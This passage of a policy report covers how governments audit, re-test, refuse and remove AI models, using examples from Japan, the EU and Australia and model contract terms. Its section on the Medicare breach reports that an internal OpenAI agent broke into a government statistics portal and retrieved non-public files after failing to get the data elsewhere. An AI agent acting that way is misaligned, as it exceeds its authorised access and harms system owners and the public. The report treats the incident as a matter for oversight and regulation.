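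Classifying text by its style does no better at detecting quantisation. In earlier research, a classifier could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried it on quantised and original versions of the same model, its accuracy was around 50%, the same as chance.

Two newer methods compare a hosting company's answers with those from a copy of the model that the auditor runs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the company. The test scores that answer and ranks it among many answers the auditor's copy gives to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across the whole range. Sending each prompt only once also makes the audit look more like ordinary traffic, so it is harder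 for a dishonest company to detect.

*API-TAIL* (2026) aims to catch companies that swap in another model for only a small share of requests. Honest companies run the same model with slightly different settings, so a test that is too sensitive will flag all of them. The method first adjusts for the overall randomness of the answers, then counts how many remain very unlikely under the claimed model. It compares that count with the counts from honest set-ups. When the researchers adjusted other tests to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests could not detect a 10% swap with 200 requests. An *API-TAIL* audit also uses 200 requests. It costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a chip. The researchers tried it on 26 honest services and seven that served substitutes.

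Both methods require the weights, so they suit a ministry that pays a cloud company to run an open-weight model. They don't help with a closed model such as Claude Fable, because nobody outside the developer has a copy to compare it with.

Token probabilities would give the ministry a more sensitive check on a closed model. It could record them for a few hundred prompts during the audit, then run the same prompts later and look for shifts. But of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four did not return token probabilities, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service. Providers can also withdraw them, and several restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct hidden information about their models.

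*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking the reasoning summaries that some services show, since outside auditors often see little else. This could help a ministry with no other access, but the developer controls the summaries as well as the answers.

All these comparisons detect differences, but they don't show whether the differences matter. New chips could trigger an alarm without making any letter worse. A change that affects only widows' pensions could go unnoticed if none of the 25 prompts mentions them. The ministry should run the comparison every week, since it is cheap, and use its marked letters to decide how to respond when the comparison finds a difference.

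#### Cryptographic and hardware proof

The strongest methods check the model itself instead of its answers. With hardware proof, the model runs inside a secure enclave. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The ministry compares this fingerprint with the one the auditor recorded. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so in principle the method detects every change to the parts of the system it covers.

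The main weakness is therefore that a fingerprint of the weights does not reveal a new filter outside the enclave, or requests that the company quietly sends to another machine. The ministry would need a signed proof for every answer, and a fingerprint that also covers the system instructions and safeguards. It would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for most AI chips is an American company, and hope that the chip can resist tampering by the company that houses it.

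Cryptographic proof removes most of the need for that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to a particular set of weights, which it can't later change to match different weights. With each answer it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer check that those weights produced the answer without seeing them. The proof should be practically impossible to fake if the mathematics and software are sound, but Cai and colleagues report that generating proofs for large models takes substantial extra computing. They think enclaves are more promising because enclaves slow the model down less. Either way, the provider has to agree to install the system, so a small state will probably get it only if larger customers demand it too.

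### When to audit again

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to how quickly each part changes. Automated monitoring would cover the model's behaviour and settings continuously, a new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and slower matters such as the company's safety culture would get a deep assessment at intervals. For the pensions ministry, the rules might look like this:

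| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New weights, or more training | Repeat the full service test before clerks get the new version |
| New system instructions, filters or tools | Run the private letters and a short safeguard test in each official language |
| An unexplained difference in outputs | Ask the developer for its change record and run the private letters |
| A serious incident involving the same model elsewhere | Test for that behaviour in the ministry's own set-up |
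| A change in pension law | Write new test letters, even if the model is the same |
| A year with none of these | Repeat the service test anyway |

The ministry should also write down what to do if a check fails and who can stop the service. Otherwise, if a check fails on a Friday evening, the service could keep sending the letters until staff meet on Monday.

#### Japan's rule on major updates

Japan has put re-testing into its rules for government purchasing. *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2026) revises a first version from May 2025 and took effect on 1 September. The full Japanese text (Digital Agency, 2026) makes the officials who run a system mainly responsible for re-testing it. After a major update or large-scale extra training, they must check quality, bias, security and costs before releasing the new version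 to users. They can take the system's purpose and the expense into account, so a tool for searching internal documents needs less testing than one that advises citizens.

Suppliers must also, as a rule, be able to state which model and version they use, and they must reduce the risks of a major update. The guideline suggests doing this by testing the new version's quality and safety, but a supplier may propose another method. It also suggests that suppliers tell users what an update changed and why. I would make this compulsory, because officials can't check an update they don't know about.

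The guideline's rule on updates doesn't define "major". If the developer decides, it has a reason to call most updates minor, since a major one means extra checks for its customers and perhaps a delayed sale. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide. The update from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 sounds small, but it cut severely harmful actions in one of Anthropic's simulations by more than half. An update that increased such actions could have an equally small change in version number. New system instructions or a new filter might not count as a model update.

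It would be better for the developer to report every type of change on an agreed list, and for the government to decide which changes are major by measuring their effects. The ministry could treat an update as major if it moves the error rate past a limit fixed in advance, or if the output comparison raises an alarm that the developer can't explain. A central team could run the first tests and publish its decision, so that twenty ministries using the same model don't each have to argue about it.

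Few governments could impose such a reporting duty on developers by law. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped are binding, and that actual duties mostly fall on those who buy, deploy or distribute AI. Japan's guideline fits this pattern. Most governments will therefore have to put the list of changes in the purchase contract.

### Freezing a version or accepting updates

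Staying on one snapshot keeps the audit valid for longer but means missing security improvements. Attackers keep finding new ways past a model's safeguards, and a method that works on a frozen model will go on working. Japan's officials face this conflict because their guideline calls for checking major updates first, but also for considering patches or model updates when they find a vulnerability.

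Freezing a model has other limits. A frozen model may give outdated pension rates, and clerks may start using it for tasks that nobody tested. The developer of a hosted model can also end the freeze by retiring the snapshot, but it can't do this to open weights on the ministry's own computers.

The ministry could avoid part of the dilemma by freezing the weights and letting the developer update the filters, with a short test after each change. A filter update is easier to reverse than a new model, and the most likely harm is that it blocks some legitimate letters. For an urgent security flaw, the ministry could accept the fix at once and test it within two days, with clerks checking every draft more carefully until then.

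The ministry should introduce new weights more slowly. Suppose it handles 10,000 letters a week and gives 1,000 of them to the new version. If the true error rate has risen from 5% to 10% and clerks catch half the errors, the share of drafts they correct will rise from 2.5% to 5%. By the same formula as before, the ministry needs about 900 letters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, so one week is enough. The comparison works only if the clerks are equally careful with both versions.

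During the week of the trial, about 25 more people would get a wrong letter than if the ministry had kept the old version. To avoid this, the ministry can have the new version draft replies that nobody sends, and pay experts to mark them. That is the better choice when a mistake could stop someone's pension, but a live trial is reasonable for routine acknowledgements.

Whichever it chooses, the ministry should set an end date for the freeze when it signs off the audit. The date should fall well before the developer is likely to retire the frozen version, so that the ministry can test the replacement against it while both are available.

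## Deciding to refuse a model

Someone will eventually have to decide whether the pensions ministry keeps a model that has failed a check or whose developer has been in the news. The ministry should set the rules for that decision, along with its error limits, before the first test, when nobody knows whom they will help.

### Rules to settle beforehand

For each error limit, the ministry needs to write down what it will do if a result crosses it. For example, if more than 1% of drafts contain a wrong entitlement, the ministry moves the model back to drafting acknowledgements. If letters have reached a third party, the ministry suspends the service the same day.

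One named official should make the decision, with a deputy to cover holidays. That official shouldn't be the person who bought the model, because refusing it would mean admitting a mistake, or one of the testers, who might soften their findings if they also had to answer for the consequences. A single official, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, signed Australia's 2025 ban on DeepSeek's products in government.

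How much proof that official needs should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious fault, L the loss from keeping a faulty model, and C the cost of giving up a sound one. Refusal is the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a faulty model would cost pensioners £9 million. Before the ministry signs a contract, choosing another supplier costs £1 million, so a 10% probability of a serious fault is enough to refuse the model. After two years of use, removing it costs £9 million, and the threshold rises to 50%. Nobody will know these figures precisely, but even rough estimates show that the same evidence can justify declining a model without justifying its removal. A short suspension needs less proof than removal because it costs less.

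The developer should have a chance to reply, since the fault may lie in the ministry's own software. But to reply fully, it needs to see the evidence, which includes the private test letters. In cases that could end in a fine, the EU's implementing regulation normally has the European Commission show its unredacted file only to named outside lawyers and experts, who can't pass the contents to the developer. A ministry could do the same with its letters. In an emergency, it can suspend the model first and hear the developer afterwards.

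The ministry should also withhold approval when it lacks evidence because a developer refused access without justification or because the developer's home government blocked access, as the White House did with British testers in September. Only the refusal counts against the developer, which isn't to blame for its government's decision, but the ministry knows no more about the model when a government blocks access than when a developer refuses it.

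Inconclusive results are more common and easier to mishandle. The ministry can allow low-risk uses for a fixed period, say three months, while it collects more evidence. If the period ends without an answer, permission should lapse automatically so that it doesn't become permanent without anyone deciding to approve it.

### Who should have to prove what

The outcome can depend on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the ministry tests 300 letters against its 1% limit, at 95% confidence. If the developer has to show that the true error rate is below 1%, a single error is enough to fail. If the ministry has to show that the rate is above 1%, it needs at least seven errors, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce seven or more about 3% of the time. With one to six errors, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

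There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer holds most of the evidence, and if the state has to prove a fault, the developer gains by withholding it. Pharmaceutical companies have to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and few people think regulators should instead have to prove that it is unsafe or ineffective.

However, nobody can prove some of the things a state would like to know. For example, no audit available today can show that a model has no hidden trigger. Strictly requiring developers to prove such things would therefore exclude every frontier model, and officials would probably respond by waiving the requirement for suppliers they like. Refusing a model can also harm people: if clerks working alone get 2% of pension entitlements wrong, a ministry that refuses a model with a 1.5% error rate leaves pensioners with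 more errors than the model would have made.

Who bears the burden of proof should probably depend on whether the government is declining to buy a model or banning others from using it. A ministry buying a model can ask the supplier for proof, as any customer can, and doesn't have to buy. A state that wants to stop law firms and private citizens from using a model is restricting other people's choices, so it should have to justify the ban. A developer can't prove that a model has no hidden loyalties, so on that question the ministry can ask for what the developer can provide, such as access to the weights and training records, and base its decision on those.

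### Graded responses

A government that can only approve or ban a model will usually approve it, because a ban is drastic. It also needs options short of a ban. The standards of proof suggested below rise with the number of people affected.

| Response | What it could mean in practice | Suggested standard of proof | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Clerks check every draft, and the developer has 30 days to fix the fault | A failed test or an unexplained change | The ministry |
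| Limited uses | The model drafts acknowledgements but no letters about entitlements | Too little evidence to approve the riskier use | The ministry |
| Suspension | Clerks write the letters while experts investigate | Reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm | The ministry for its own service, a regulator for everyone |
| Ban in government | No public body may use the model | A serious fault or security risk that conditions can't fix | Central government |
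| Ban on the market | Nobody may supply the model | Strong evidence that a court can review | A regulator with a statute behind it |

A suspension needs a review date and a list of what the developer must do to end it. A ban on government use must carefully define what it covers. Officials may delete a developer's app from every phone and still use the same model in their word processor, because another company has built it in. That may be fine if the worry is where the data go, but not if it is how the model behaves.

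### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest powers over a model. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act's general duties on documentation and representation, or to take measures to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that disobeys faces the fines described earlier.

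The Commission can ask for risk-reducing measures only if its own evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it has to meet only the general condition that the step be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, these rules let the Commission withdraw a model without the evaluation it would need to demand a better filter. A court would be unlikely to read them that way, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so in practice a withdrawal will probably need an evaluation too.

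The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products built on models. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching the market, and recall takes it out of use where customers already have it. If the same meanings apply to models, a withdrawal would stop new sales, and a recall would also require the pensions ministry in Lisbon to stop using the model. The distinction is less clear for a hosted model, because the developer supplies it afresh with every request. Article 93 doesn't mention customers who already depend on the model, so the Commission would have to include any transition period in its decision.

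#### Binding commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before it asks for a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer changes to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

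A deal of this kind is the most likely result of any early case, because the developer avoids a verdict and the Commission gets changes without years in court. The risk is that the developer commits to something too vague to test, such as "strengthen containment", instead of a testable promise to run no hacking test with open internet access.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures don't work, the developer's information was wrong or incomplete, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground is useful because a new version of a model can appear every two months.

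A ministry may have a small part in this. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for "downstream providers", as Mätzler notes. These are organisations that build a model into their own systems, so a ministry that wrote its own letter-drafting software might count as one. If the ministry's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission has to hear the ministry's views before closing them.

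#### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

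This is the fastest way for any regulator in the EU to stop a frontier model under the AI Act, and it doesn't require a completed evaluation. The paragraph sets no time limit on the measures. A developer would probably challenge the legal basis. The Commission wrote this power into an implementing regulation whose stated basis is two provisions of the Act, one on procedures for evaluations and one on procedures for fines. In the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, the power to order interim measures is in the law itself. The developer could plausibly argue that a power to block a product is too important to be treated as a procedural detail.

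#### Whether the Commission has used any of this

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any Article 93 measure, binding commitment or interim measure. On 11 September, however, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The formal proceedings that Stanciuc describes as possible this month would concern fines, and the Commission doesn't need to open them before it uses Article 93.

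Enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives an idea of how long a decision could take. The Commission opened proceedings against the platform X in December 2023, within months of the law applying to it, and first fined the company two years later. If the AI Office moves at that speed, OpenAI and Anthropic will have replaced the models in question many times before it reaches a decision.

### Six refusals

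National governments have moved much faster, mostly with older laws. The table compares six well-known cases.

| Case | Ground | Legal basis | Duration and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | Collecting personal data for training without a legal basis; no age checks | Emergency order under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Four weeks, until OpenAI made changes |
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | Inadequate answers about its use of personal data | Emergency order under the GDPR | No end date |
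| South Korea, DeepSeek, February 2025 | Weak privacy terms and transfers of data to other companies | Regulator's recommendation under the privacy act, which DeepSeek accepted | Ten weeks for new downloads, until DeepSeek made changes |
| Australia, DeepSeek on government devices, February 2025 | Security risk, including exposure to orders from a foreign government | Mandatory direction under the government's protective security rules | No end date |
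| Indonesia, Grok, January 2026 | Sexual images of real people made without consent | 2020 ministerial regulation on online services | Three weeks, then conditional access after written promises from X |
| Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Sexual images of real people made without consent | Communications law of 1998 | Twelve days, until X added safeguards |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT ten days after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. The Garante then published a list of conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April. The investigation continued long after the ban, and in December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

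When the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after publishing its questions, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law and suspended new downloads, while existing users kept their access. New downloads resumed by the end of April.

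The four refusals that ended did so because the developer changed something or promised to. In these cases a temporary ban was a way to bargain. It worked within weeks on companies that wanted the customers, but got little from a company that denied the law applied to it. Australia was not bargaining when it banned DeepSeek. No change to the company's privacy notice would put it beyond the Chinese government's reach, so the ban has no obvious way to end.

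#### How many rested on a technical audit

None of the six refusals rested on an audit of the model. South Korea came closest. Its privacy regulator examined the app's traffic and found that it was sending data to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but this tested the service around the model. Australia's direction cited a threat and risk analysis, which focused mainly on data collection and foreign law. Indonesia and Malaysia acted on images that anyone could see. CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, months after the bans on DeepSeek.

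This has a lot to do with the laws governments already had. Schwab and colleagues find that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement comes only after harm. Privacy and communications regulators already had emergency powers, but a government that wanted to refuse a model because of its hacking score or errors in Kiswahili would often have to find a new legal basis first.

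Italy's order against DeepSeek covered how two Chinese companies handled personal data, not the model itself. Anyone in the country could still download the weights or use them through another hosting company.

Public bans are a skewed sample of refusals, though. A ministry that tests a model, dislikes the result and buys another has no reason to announce it, so audits may well lead to unreported refusals at the purchasing stage.

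#### How many hit a model the state relied on

None of these refusals is publicly known to have stopped a public service. Italy blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch, when few offices had built anything on it. Australia directed agencies to remove DeepSeek wherever they found it, but the model that had made the company famous was two weeks old. Grok was mainly a chatbot attached to a social network.

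C was therefore low for these governments. A mistaken ban would harm private users and the developer, but the government could lift it within a fortnight with little lasting damage. Their experience offers the pensions ministry very little guidance on whether to refuse a model it has already used for two years.

### The Medicare breach

Australia came closer to the hard case in 2026. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

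| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
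| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, including four weeks in which it knew and hadn't told the agency, and the government accounts for the other nine. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nobody appears to have been responsible for recognising that this tip was unusual and telephoning the Prime Minister's office.

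By the time ministers could decide anything, the agent's run was long over and technicians were already fixing the portal, so the decision no longer mattered much for safety. The damage was small. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports the government's account that the agent obtained no personal details, and that the non-public data were aggregated and have since been published. But for three months the government did not know what had happened, and the delay would have been the same if the agent had found patients' records.

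Australia did not ban OpenAI's models after the breach, although it banned DeepSeek from government devices without accusing it of breaking into anything. The difference is partly reasonable, because an unreleased agent caused the breach and removing the public product from officials' computers would not have prevented it. But Australian agencies also had more to lose from a ban on OpenAI's models. In 2024 about 7,600 public servants took part in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which used those models, whereas hardly anyone in government needed DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced the decision.

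#### What Australia has proposed since

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal controls, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The government wanted more, and on 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), companies would face these penalties for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

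*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Australia's rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. Covering development avoids the argument the EU is having about accidents in a laboratory.

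Ministers also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company took no reasonable steps to stop it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

The Medicare breach strengthened an existing plan. In July, before the government knew about the breach, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of national AI standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* gave early 2027 as the date for the legislation. The November announcement gave no date for the bill and no penalty amounts. As reported, the bill also includes no power to suspend a model or take it off the market, so Australia could punish a developer but might not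 be able to refuse its model. It could refuse the model if the duties turn out to be conditions of entry that the regulator can enforce by exclusion.

A government can make some repairs without a statute by putting a duty to report incidents into its purchase contracts, with a deadline in hours and a phone line staffed at night. The duty should cover incidents during the developer's own tests and incidents at any public body. A contract limited to the purchased service would not have helped Services Australia, which was OpenAI's victim in this case.

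### Pressure from the home government

A government may have the evidence and legal power to refuse a model and still hesitate, because the developer's home government can threaten tariffs or cut off access to other models in response.

Threats of tariffs are common. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs in July 2026 after it fined Google $1 billion under its competition rules for digital markets, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative listed European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU didn't change how it treated American technology firms. The list included Mistral, the developer a European government would probably turn to if it dropped an American model.

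The evidence on whether such threats work is mixed. The AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026, a few weeks after the tariff threat, so the threat did not stop the easiest kind of enforcement. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a fine on Google because its own trade commissioner objected, then imposed €2.95 billion a few days later. Canada gave way completely in June 2025, dropping a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and few smaller states are better placed to resist.

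None of these cases involved refusing an AI model. Three of the six refusals above affected American products, and no known retaliation followed. But those refusals were short, and few governments would want to defend a product refused over sexual images of children. No government has yet refused a leading American model because an audit found its safeguards too weak, which would be a more direct challenge.

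Loss of access may be the more serious threat for a state that depends on several models from one country. The June export directive and the autumn request about British testing show that the US government can cut off foreign users within days. Neither was a punishment for refusing a model, and no government has said publicly that fear of punishment changed its decision. But a pensions minister could fear losing access without having been threatened.

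Governments also hesitate to refuse a model because they want investment. Albanese warned in July against leaving national sovereignty "to the control of foreign monopolies" and said in the same speech that the government was serious about attracting frontier AI companies. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had brought more scrutiny to the country's technology relations with the United States. A minister who hopes for a data centre will find reasons, some of which may be good, to impose conditions on a model rather than suspend it.

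Most of this influence leaves no trace because officials never propose the refusals it deters. Fixing the criteria in advance helps somewhat, since a minister who overrides them has to do so visibly. The rules could also require the decision-maker to record every contact with a foreign government or its embassy about the case, and to publish the record a year later. Refusing jointly with other states spreads the retaliation among them, but it also means waiting for the most nervous state to agree. The easiest protection is to refuse early, while the model is one of several bids and turning it down looks like an ordinary purchasing decision.

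## Removing a model that public services already use

Suppose the pensions ministry missed its chance to refuse a model early and has used it for two years. It must now remove the model because a regulator has ordered it to, the model has failed the ministry's own tests, or the developer is retiring that version. The ministry has to find every place where the model runs and move the work to another model or back to people. It also needs a contract that lets it stop using the model.

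### What ties a service to one model

An engineer can change the name of the model in the ministry's software in a few minutes, but getting equally good letters from the new model takes much longer. The ministry's instructions include many small corrections, such as "never round the weekly rate", which engineers added because the old model kept making the same mistakes. Another model will make different mistakes, and may apply the old corrections too literally. Agents are harder to move than letter-drafting tools because each step depends on the one before. If the new model words one request to the case system differently, every later step can fail.

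The American military had this problem with Maven, an intelligence analysis and weapons targeting platform made by the data company Palantir. ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, citing Reuters, reports that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude.

If the ministry has paid for a fine-tuned version of a closed model, it usually can't keep that version when it switches models, because the developer won't hand over the weights. It can keep the training examples and use them to train another model. Some stored data may also be unusable with the new model. Many systems search documents by turning each one into a long list of numbers, and lists made by different models can't be compared. The ministry still has its documents, but it has to process the whole archive again before the search works.

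The contract for the model may be with a cloud company that offers only some developers' models, so replacing the model can require moving to another cloud company and doing new security checks. Other suppliers' products may also contain the model, and only those suppliers can replace it there.

Staffing is probably the hardest part to restore. The ministry moved half its letter-writers to other work when it adopted the model. Some of them have since retired, and the newer clerks have only corrected the model's drafts.

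### Making an inventory

The ministry can't remove a model from places it doesn't know about. In March 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" after announcing that it was disabling Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It would have been better to identify dependencies and alternatives before the announcement. In the same week, National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) advised American contractors to assess their use of Anthropic's technology immediately and prepare contingency plans.

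A ministry can start looking for the model in its contracts and invoices, but these show only what it knowingly bought. Engineers can also search the ministry's code for model providers' addresses and access keys, and check network logs for computers that contact those addresses. Neither method finds a model that runs on a supplier's own servers, so the ministry has to ask each supplier which models its product uses, including any from subcontractors. For example, a programmer can choose Claude inside GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, and the ministry's invoice will name only Microsoft. Staff at the US State Department received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor.

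Clerks may also use private accounts. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official describes paying for Claude personally and finishing work at home in 20 minutes that took four hours on government systems. Staff who do this won't answer a survey honestly if they expect punishment, so the ministry should promise an amnesty and ask what the official tools lack.

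For each use, the inventory should record:

- the exact model and version, and every company between the ministry and the developer
- the official responsible for the service
- the data the service sends and stores
- how long the service could stop before someone is harmed
- when staff last did the task without the model.

The answer to the last question will often be "never". The ministry can check the list by blocking the model for an hour on a quiet afternoon. IT staff call this a scream test because complaints reveal the forgotten users. The ministry should warn the services it already knows about and exclude any where an hour's outage could hurt someone.

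### The contract terms that make removal possible

A right to terminate is not enough by itself, because a ministry that can leave with 30 days' notice but needs 12 weeks to move would stop its own service by using that right. The terms below are suggestions for a ministry in this position.

| Term | What the contract could provide |
|---|---|
| Termination | The ministry can leave at any time with 30 days' notice, and at once after a serious fault |
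| Suspension | The ministry can stop using the model the same day on safety grounds, without a penalty or a minimum charge |
| Retirement notice | The developer gives at least 120 days' notice before withdrawing a version |
| Help with leaving | The old version keeps running at the old price until the move is finished, for up to six months |
| Data return | The ministry gets its files, instructions and logs in an open format, and the developer then deletes its copies |
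| Portability | The ministry owns its training examples, test letters and corrections, and gets fine-tuned weights where the licence allows |
| Audit | The ministry can check deletion and investigate past errors for two years after it leaves |
| Other suppliers | Any supplier has to name the models in its product and replace one on request within a fixed time |

Developers will resist the suspension clause most. They reserve computing power for large customers, and a ministry that regretted its purchase could call any week of poor performance a safety problem to avoid paying. A fair compromise would let the ministry suspend the model first and have an independent expert review the decision afterwards. If the expert finds that the ministry had no reasonable grounds, the ministry pays for the suspended weeks. Without some such protection, an official who suspects a fault has to weigh the risk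 to pensioners' money against a certain bill for the suspended service.

#### What the EU Data Act provides

The EU's Data Act gives customers a legal right to part of this. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since 12 September 2025 and cover software and computing power used over a network, which probably includes most hosted models. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It then has 30 days to complete the transition, and must keep the service running and give reasonable help during that time. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, but it must explain why. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs.

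After the transition, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge the customer no more than the provider's own costs for the switch, and after that date it may not charge for switching at all. The rules are less strict for services that a provider has largely built for one customer, which could matter to a ministry with a heavily adapted system.

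These rules have three gaps for a ministry that depends on one model. Early termination penalties don't count as switching charges, so leaving a fixed three-year contract early can still be expensive. The right to export data excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, and a developer would almost certainly claim that protection for a fine-tuned version of its closed model. Finally, the switching rules don't oblige a developer to keep an old version available for customers who want to stay.

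#### Model clauses and published agreements

The EU's model contract clauses for public purchases of AI, which the Commission's procurement community updated in March 2025, give the buyer audit rights and set rules on who may use the data sets. But they leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a ministry that attaches them to a weak contract will still have trouble leaving the provider. A separate expert group has drafted standard cloud contract clauses for the Data Act, which cover switching, termination and changes the provider makes without the customer's agreement. A ministry would do well to use both sets, since neither is enough alone.

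In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to protect themselves against dependence on one AI supplier. The memorandum calls for contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It covers only purchases begun since autumn 2025 and excludes national security systems, so it probably did little to help when the military had to remove Claude a few months later.

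Published agreements between governments and developers are much vaguer. Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July. Both describe how the company and the government might use AI in public services, and neither is legally binding. They contain no notice period for retiring a model and no duty to help a ministry move to a competitor. That is normal for a memorandum, and the purchase contracts may be better, but a ministry shouldn't rely on a signed memorandum for protection.

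### An invented example with 40 applications

In a hypothetical example, a government finds 40 applications that use one model. Adapting each application to a replacement and retesting it takes three staff-weeks. The total is 40 × 3 = 120 staff-weeks, so a team of ten needs 12 weeks, or 84 days.

A 60-day retirement notice is more than three weeks too short for a team of ten to get 40 applications ready. If each person works on one application at a time and takes three weeks to finish it, the team has 20 ready by day 42. The next ten are ready on day 63, three days after the old model stops, and the last ten on day 84. Fourteen people could do the 120 staff-weeks of work in 60 days if they could divide it perfectly. If each application needs one person for three weeks, the government needs 20 people, because each has time to finish only two.

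All this assumes that the government already has a replacement. If it takes four weeks to choose one and sign a contract, the first ten applications are ready on day 49 and the last on day 112.

An immediate safety order is worse because none of the applications is ready. The government can't meet the order by working faster, so it has to decide which services go first and what people do in the meantime.

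#### What triage changes

Suppose eight of the 40 applications are essential because they affect payments or urgent cases. Staff can do the work of another 20 by hand for a while. The remaining 12, such as a tool that suggests titles for internal reports, can stay off for months. If the team starts with the essential applications, its first batch of ten will include all eight.

| Situation | Applications ready when the old model stops | Longest gap in an essential service, worst order | Longest gap, essential services first |
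|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks' warning | 40 | None | None |
| 60-day notice | 20 | 24 days | None |
| 60-day notice, four weeks to choose a replacement | 10 | 52 days | None |
| Immediate order, replacement ready | 0 | 84 days | 21 days |
| Immediate order, four weeks to choose a replacement | 0 | 112 days | 49 days |

Triage therefore solves most of the retirement problem without extra staff. After a safety order, it greatly shortens the gap but can't close it, so people have to do the essential work for at least three weeks.

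#### What manual working changes

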